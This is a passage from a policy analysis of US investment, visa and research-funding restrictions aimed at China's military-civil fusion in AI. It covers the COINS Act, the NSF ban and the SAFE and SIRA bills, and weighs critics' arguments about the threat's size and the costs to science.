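That is above the threshold for notice and well below the threshold for a ban. The fund can buy the shares and must notify the Treasury only afterwards, within 30 days of completing the deal. If the start-up were developing a 200-billion-parameter model on the same data, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the fund could not invest. The fund also could not invest if the start-up intended the smaller model for identifying military targets.

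American investors cannot avoid the restrictions by investing through a foreign entity they control. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that they must stop any such entity from making a deal that they could not make themselves.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the limits. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On computation alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek and only had to notify the Treasury, although CSET found the company's models in the PLA's requests. The ban on systems meant for military use might still apply, but only if DeepSeek intended that use, and a company that lets anyone download its models may not specifically intend the PLA to use them.

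#### The COINS Act

Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence law signed on 18 December 2025. Until then, the programme had rested on Biden's order, which a later president could have revoked. The act's statement of purpose, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, refers to "military modernization efforts, surveillance states, and human rights abuses" but not to fusion. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It also extends the programme to five more countries, including Russia and Iran, where sanctions already leave Americans little to invest in. The act expires after seven years.

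The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue regulations, and the present rule applies until they are ready. The most important change may be to who counts as Chinese. The law firm Covington gives the example of a chipmaker outside China whose Chinese shareholder owns 15 percent and has a board seat. The present rule would normally not cover this company. Under the act, an investor will have to determine whether it is "subject to the direction or control" of the Chinese shareholder, which Congress did not define. The act does help investors by providing for advisory opinions, which the Treasury had declined to offer.

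### Research

The first research measure to name MCF was Trump's proclamation of 29 May 2020, which barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from getting student and exchange visas if they have worked or studied at, or taken money from, an organization that "implements or supports" the MCF strategy. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation defines the strategy as China's acquisition and diversion of foreign technology for military purposes, which leaves out nearly everything that Chinese planners meant by the term, such as shared factories and civilian logistics. The State Department decides which organizations qualify and has not published a list, so applicants cannot check whether their university counts.

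The public Section 1286 list had 130 institutions in its July 2026 version, according to ABC News' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), an Associated Press story. Most are Chinese, including the University of Science and Technology of China, but some are Russian or Iranian. The Pentagon accuses them of activities that increase the risk of US-funded research being misappropriated. A bill now before Congress describes all the institutions on the list as supporting China's military-civil fusion strategy, which cannot be right for the Russian and Iranian ones. The July update also added some of China's most prominent universities, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

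Congress has tied Pentagon research funding to these listings. The 2026 defence law extends an existing limit on Pentagon funds for fundamental research done in collaboration with certain academic institutions. *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary from the Association of American Universities, describes the limit as restricting funding where an individual receives support from a body on the 1286 list. The limit therefore applies to open research, which export rules do not restrict.

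On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon went further and told 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships and end the problematic ones within two weeks or risk losing funding. The Pentagon didn't name the universities, but an unnamed official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins.

In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 audited universities had "fully mitigated" their identified relationships with listed bodies through more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities of Concern* (2026). Some of the actions were precautionary and concerned bodies not on the list. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release the Select Committee on the CCP issued the same day, described these as more than 80 terminated collaborations with "Chinese entities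 of concern". The Pentagon's figure doesn't support that description, because it covers foreign bodies in general and doesn't separate joint research from other relationships. It also doesn't show how many of the ties involved AI, or whether any had helped the PLA.

#### The National Science Foundation's letter

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of American university science, most of it with no military purpose. On 8 July 2026 it announced that it would stop funding research done with organizations on US restricted lists, or with their employees. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. Senior researchers on a grant would also have to give up any post at a listed organization, and any research money from one, while the grant lasts.

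The letter draws on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. They include the 1260H and 1286 lists, but also lists from the customs service and the telecoms regulator. UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, reminds its researchers that the government drew up these lists under different laws and for different purposes. An organization could therefore become off limits to an American biologist for reasons unrelated to the PLA. Still, the ban is narrower than the headline of Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) suggests. It depends on where scientists work, not on their nationality, and does not cover those at unlisted Chinese universities.

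Both the university and its senior researchers would have to certify compliance when they apply. *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, warns that a false certification could bring penalties under the False Claims Act, even though the letter never defines "collaboration". Careful universities will probably avoid anything that might count as collaboration.

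The ban's start date is less clear. Inside Higher Ed gave it as 1 October 2026, but that is only the first day of the fiscal year in which the NSF said it intended to act, and the letter sets no effective date. University of South Alabama's *Research Security*, a guidance page for staff, states that the NSF has begun to incorporate the restrictions ahead of full implementation. Applicants may therefore face parts of the ban before the NSF settles its final terms.

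### The SAFE and SIRA bills

Moolenaar has twice tried to write a single rule for all federal agencies. The first attempt, the SAFE Research Act, is set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025). It would have denied federal science grants to university researchers who had an "affiliation" with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose collaborators did, at the time of applying or in the previous five years. The only exception to the five-year rule was for researchers who ended the tie within 90 days of the law's enactment. An affiliation could be any partnership, agreement or teaching relationship, and anyone in China who had co-written a paper with the applicant in those five years counted as a collaborator.

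Besides listed entities, the definition of "hostile" covered any body that was subject to the "jurisdiction or influence" of an adversary government and supported certain activities, among them military modernisation, work on dual-use items and censorship. Every university in China is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, so one could fall outside the definition only if it supported none of these activities. They included integrating civilian capabilities for military purposes, which describes military-civil fusion without naming it. For five years after a grant ended, researchers would also have needed permission to share unpublished results or expertise from it with any "hostile" body.

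According to the American Institute of Physics, the House included the measure in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025 after the American Physical Society and university groups opposed it.

In May 2026, Moolenaar introduced its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. The bill applies a simpler test, based on whether any federal research money supports a collaboration with a body on a US restricted list, or with a person associated with one. It names 14 lists and allows the president or certain cabinet members to add others. Joint papers, shared data and visiting posts count as collaboration if they are part of the funded work. An agency can grant a waiver for national security, or for an essential scientific or public health purpose that it cannot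 reasonably achieve otherwise.

An American computer scientist who wrote one paper with a colleague at Beihang in 2024, without federal money, might apply in 2027 for a federal grant to study medical imaging. Under the SAFE Research Act, the agency would have had to refuse the grant or issue a waiver, because the co-author works at a listed university. Under the SIRA Act, the paper is irrelevant, and the scientist could keep working with Beihang as long as none of the grant paid for it.

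That makes the SIRA Act much easier to obey, since a university can check a name against a list. It also leaves a gap by the hawks' own reasoning, because they worry about the know-how researchers carry in their heads. Keeping two projects in separate accounts doesn't stop a scientist from using knowledge from one in the other. The SAFE Research Act addressed that problem, but it penalised people for ties that were lawful, unfunded and sometimes already over.

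The SIRA Act was still a bill in the autumn of 2026. On 19 October Moolenaar was urging Congress to pass it and had recently asked the Pentagon to lengthen the 1286 list. The yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which usually carries such measures, was also unfinished. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a text passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the 2027 NDAA by its Senate bill number. Without legislation, the NSF's ban remains an agency policy that a later administration could withdraw.

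## The case that the threat is overstated, and the replies

Critics of these restrictions disagree with one another about China. Some scholars of the Chinese military think military-civil fusion (MCF) is less complete and less compulsory than US officials say. Universities and working scientists rarely argue about that. Most accept that some Chinese partners are a risk, but object to rules that would also end work with harmless ones. CSET's analysts broadly agree with the hawks about China but disagree with them about how to respond.

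### How fused is China?

Kania and Laskai at CNAS built their 2021 report around four beliefs they had met in Washington and considered myths:

- MCF is a new policy and Xi Jinping's own.
- It gives China a clear, perhaps decisive, military advantage over the United States.
- Chinese law obliges companies to take part.
- Nearly every Chinese enterprise takes part, so research with almost any Chinese partner is likely to end up helping the PLA.

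Those who think the threat is overstated argue that Chinese leaders push fusion so hard because earlier attempts had stalled. The licences a private company needs for defence work could cost up to a million yuan (about $141,000) and take years to obtain. State arms makers also protected their monopolies. Published investment figures overstate the money behind the policy. More than 35 military-civil fusion funds set up since 2015 expected to raise over $68.5 billion in total, but officials often announce fundraising targets, and some funds do not spend all they have.

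Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system, and Chinese experts still regard the United States as the country where fusion has gone furthest. Kania and Laskai credit that system with the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth.

Their case against the third belief is mostly legal. Vice President Mike Pence had said that companies in China must share technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat", and the investor Peter Thiel had said that a constitutional amendment required this for all research. The amendment was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members, and it merely lists MCF among other strategies. Kania and Laskai found no statute that makes participation compulsory. China's legislature put an MCF law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but was still making little progress in 2020.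 Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the policy back, which suggests that existing security laws did not already compel participation.

They don't claim that Chinese companies are free to refuse. If the state badly wants a particular invention, it can take it, with or without a law. But a modern weapon can have tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and threats are a poor way to get that many firms to cooperate. Most MCF policies therefore offer incentives. Companies can also stall, as the ride-hailing firm Didi did when a regulator asked for user data and Didi supplied it on paper.

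The Didi example is less persuasive now. In 2022 regulators fined the company about $1.2 billion over its handling of data, after a long campaign against the large internet firms, so a Chinese executive who gets an unwelcome request today has more reason to comply than one did in 2019. The legal point has held up better, though some hawks still ignore it. In *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* at a hearing on research security, Moolenaar argued that no company in China is truly private and cited a "2017 national security law" as proof. The National Security Law dates from 2015, so he probably meant the National Intelligence Law of 2017.

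On the fourth belief, Kania and Laskai cite Chinese experts who estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of private high-tech enterprises did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010. At that rate, an American investor who picked a Chinese start-up at random would probably not have found a military supplier. But China had about 225,000 officially certified high-tech enterprises in 2019, so if the estimate refers to that category and most of the firms were private, roughly 4,000 companies did defence work.

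Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at CSET, answered the sceptics in *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, published in Foreign Policy in February 2021. She accepted that fusion was unfinished but argued that an incomplete policy can still be dangerous, and that the United States should manage the risk while keeping the collaboration it benefits from. The argument is strongest for software and other goods where a few suppliers are enough. A navy that wants better software for detecting submarines can get it from one or two capable firms, even if 98 percent of the sector is working on something else.

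Kania's emphasis had shifted by April 2023. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania 2023), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, called the policy "a consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States and said its effects would likely be largest in newer fields such as space, robotics and AI. Later accounts mostly agree that fusion has produced results but still has serious problems. Lee concludes that it has sped up the PLA's modernisation despite internal barriers. War on the Rocks credits it with steadier research on AI and other dual-use technology, and with results such as drone swarms and AI-enabled command systems, but finds persistent faults in military procurement.

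Opinions differ more about the trend. CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025) summarises an article in which Bresnick and McFaul describe China as rapidly integrating civilian innovation into its forces. Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describes the successor policy, national strategic integration, as opaque and "still in its infancy". The 2 percent figure is now seven years old, and CSET's contract data show that private firms routinely supply the PLA with AI. The sceptics' view that the state recruits these firms mainly through incentives still fits the evidence better than Pence's account.

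### Does barring collaboration protect much?

More than 750 researchers signed a letter against the SAFE Research Act. University associations directed much of their opposition at its definition of "affiliation", which they considered far too broad. For example, the ATLAS experiment at the European particle physics laboratory CERN publishes papers with around 3,000 authors, some of them at the University of Science and Technology of China, which is on US restricted lists. Read literally, the bill would have treated an American physicist on ATLAS as a collaborator of all those Chinese authors, including people the physicist had never met.

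The narrower measures that followed do not entirely remove the problem. American work on ATLAS depends on federal money, including grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In July 2026, Quaggin reported the agency's move to a full ban. Unless the NSF makes an exception, or defines "collaboration" to mean more than appearing on the same author list, the same physicist could face the same problem again.

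Scientists also argue that restrictions offer little protection because fundamental research is published anyway. This argument prevailed in the 1980s. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson found that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open science. In 1985 President Reagan directed that fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government classify whatever it needed to protect. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, reaffirmed this principle for the NSF in 2019 and recommended treating hidden foreign ties as a breach of research integrity.

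Hawks answer that a paper leaves out much of what a collaborator learns. A study by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues gives this reply some support. They compared Chinese researchers who had American co-authors before 2018 with similar researchers who had European ones. After the United States began investigating academic ties to China that year, the quality of the first group's papers and co-authors declined relative to the second's, and the decline was largest for the most productive researchers. Both groups could still read American journals, so working with Americans had evidently given the first group something extra. That may have been prestige, since a well-known co-author attracts citations, and the study does not measure military value. But its findings count against the view that collaborators gain nothing beyond what is published.

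At least one prominent allegation involves military gain from a university laboratory. According to Legis1, a news site covering Congress, Pentagon-funded stealth research at Duke University was diverted to China and reportedly contributed to the J-20 fighter. This appears to be the case of Liu Ruopeng, who studied at Duke for a doctorate in metamaterials, engineered structures that can bend radio waves around an object. Liu went home and founded a company in Shenzhen. Prosecutors never brought charges, and Liu has denied wrongdoing. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, only about a year after Liu left, so any contribution more likely went into later versions than the original design. A ban on listed partners would not have stopped the alleged transfer, because Liu was a student at Duke.

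#### The committee's rebuttal

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) announced a report answering the universities. The report, published on 13 October, disputes claims that stricter rules would harm academic freedom, hold back innovation and overload researchers with paperwork. It also disputes the claim that universities can police themselves. It recommends passing the SIRA Act, monitoring grants after agencies award them, rewarding universities that adopt good safeguards, and suspending or debarring more researchers from federal funding when investigators find grounds.

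With it, the committee released more than 700 pages of records from the NSF's inspector general, the office that investigates fraud and misconduct in the agency's grants. The records include investigative reports, financial records, contracts from Chinese talent programmes and the forms on which researchers should have disclosed such ties. The cases involve undisclosed posts in China, pay from Chinese institutions, researchers who committed the same working time twice, and repeated failures to tell funders. Some lasted for years and spanned several grants and universities. The committee argued that some of these violations cannot be dismissed as paperwork errors, according to Webindia123's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* (2026).

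The committee is surely right on that point, because someone who draws a second salary for years and leaves it off every form has not made a clerical mistake. The records also weaken the claim that universities can police themselves, since a university cannot assess ties it does not know about.

The records are much weaker evidence for the rest of the case. None of the kinds of misconduct the committee lists is a transfer of technology to the PLA, and hiding a salary is wrong whatever the research is about. The records come from cases that investigators chose to open, so they can't show how common the problem is among the many thousands of scientists the NSF funds. It also isn't obvious that the SIRA Act would have prevented the misconduct. The act bars funded work with listed bodies, but a university can check this only if the researcher names the body, and someone willing to conceal a post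 in Wuhan from the NSF today could also conceal it under the new law.

The committee's evidence better supports its less prominent recommendations, on monitoring and debarment. Carrying them out requires staff, but Legis1 reports that the administration's budget request would cut the NSF's research security office and its inspector general by 26 percent.

The Pentagon's audits of 30 universities give both sides a little support. The Select Committee on the CCP took the outcome as proof that audits work, but the outcome also suggests that an agency can get results without a new law.

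### What does it cost?

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to catch economic spies and thieves of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it against academics accused of hiding Chinese posts or money, the same conduct documented in the inspector general's records. When MIT Technology Review examined the programme in December 2021, it found 77 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter.

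Some of the academic cases failed. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas because the false statement at issue could not have affected a federal funding decision. Other convictions stood, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber for lying about ties to a Chinese university and talent programme. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Its head of national security said that he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

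The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the initiative's last months. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened people may have been more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving never do. But the same study also tracked scientists through their publication records and found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, with about two-thirds of them going to China. Some of that increase is probably due to the pandemic and better-paid jobs in China.

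Other studies have found smaller effects on output. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper, Robert Flynn and colleagues used CVs and publication data to estimate that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to join an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019, and those who did come became 4 percent less likely to stay. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States became 2 to 6 percent less productive. Researchers in China cited American work less, but their average output did not fall. This seems to conflict with Aghion's result, but both could be right if the damage in China fell mainly on the minority of researchers with American partners.

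Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 American scientists around 2018, when the National Institutes of Health began its own investigations. Afterwards, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues had lower research output than those with partners in other countries, particularly when influential papers counted for more. All of these estimates come from a period of investigations and hostile politics, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a rule with a clear list, which might frighten people less than an open-ended inquiry does.

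Fairly few joint AI papers are at stake. WIRED examined the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest, and found that 141 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, just under 3 percent and about the same share as the year before. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reported that academics were warning of "near-complete decoupling" between the two countries' scientists because of a planned restriction on federally funded work. AI research is already closer to that than one might guess.

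The think tank MacroPolo traced the backgrounds of researchers with leading papers at the 2022 conference. It found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in America. If restrictions make even a few percent of them leave, or keep the next group from coming, the loss could easily outweigh anything the PLA would have learned from 141 papers. Researchers have not yet measured whether a list of barred institutions has that effect, as the investigations seem to have had.

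### Do controls backfire?

Some critics go further and argue that cutting ties strengthens the companies the PLA buys from. A Chinese firm that can't buy American technology has to buy Chinese, and its money pays for research by suppliers that also serve the military. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer on the Entity List, took in more than forty times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as it had a year earlier.

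Huang wants to sell chips. Beijing has also pressed Chinese companies to buy local ones, so the controls don't explain all of this. Commercial success is also different from military benefit. CSET found that the PLA was still asking for Nvidia and AMD chips in 2023 and 2024, presumably because the Chinese alternatives were worse or scarcer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chip controls most likely reduce China's computing power now and strengthen its chip industry later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years of AI matter.

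CSET's purchasing data cannot settle the question for the PLA's other suppliers. The records begin in January 2023, after most of the big restrictions, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. Many of the private vendors sell drones, software and data services, for which they may need little from America, so restrictions on them probably neither hurt nor help them much.

The investment measures may also backfire if an American fund's sale of its stake in a Chinese company removes an obstacle to that company's defence work. When Kania and Laskai wrote, companies with foreign investors could not get the licences needed for full participation in MCF, and officials seemed reluctant to work with firms that had ties overseas. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the New York Stock Exchange in 2016 and relisted in Shanghai in 2018, apparently to prove its loyalty. But foreign investment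 never barred companies from all sales to the PLA, since many military suppliers don't need the weapons licence, and Beijing could make exceptions for firms it valued.

Kania and Laskai also thought Washington could use Chinese companies' foreign ambitions to keep them out of military work. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, could lose customers abroad if they became known as PLA suppliers. That only works if avoiding military work keeps a company off Washington's lists. A company that expects to be listed anyway, because it is large, Chinese and good at AI, has less reason to turn the PLA down.

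Both sides know the precedent of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked on American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance over alleged communist ties, then kept him under watch for five years, until what he knew was out of date. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles.
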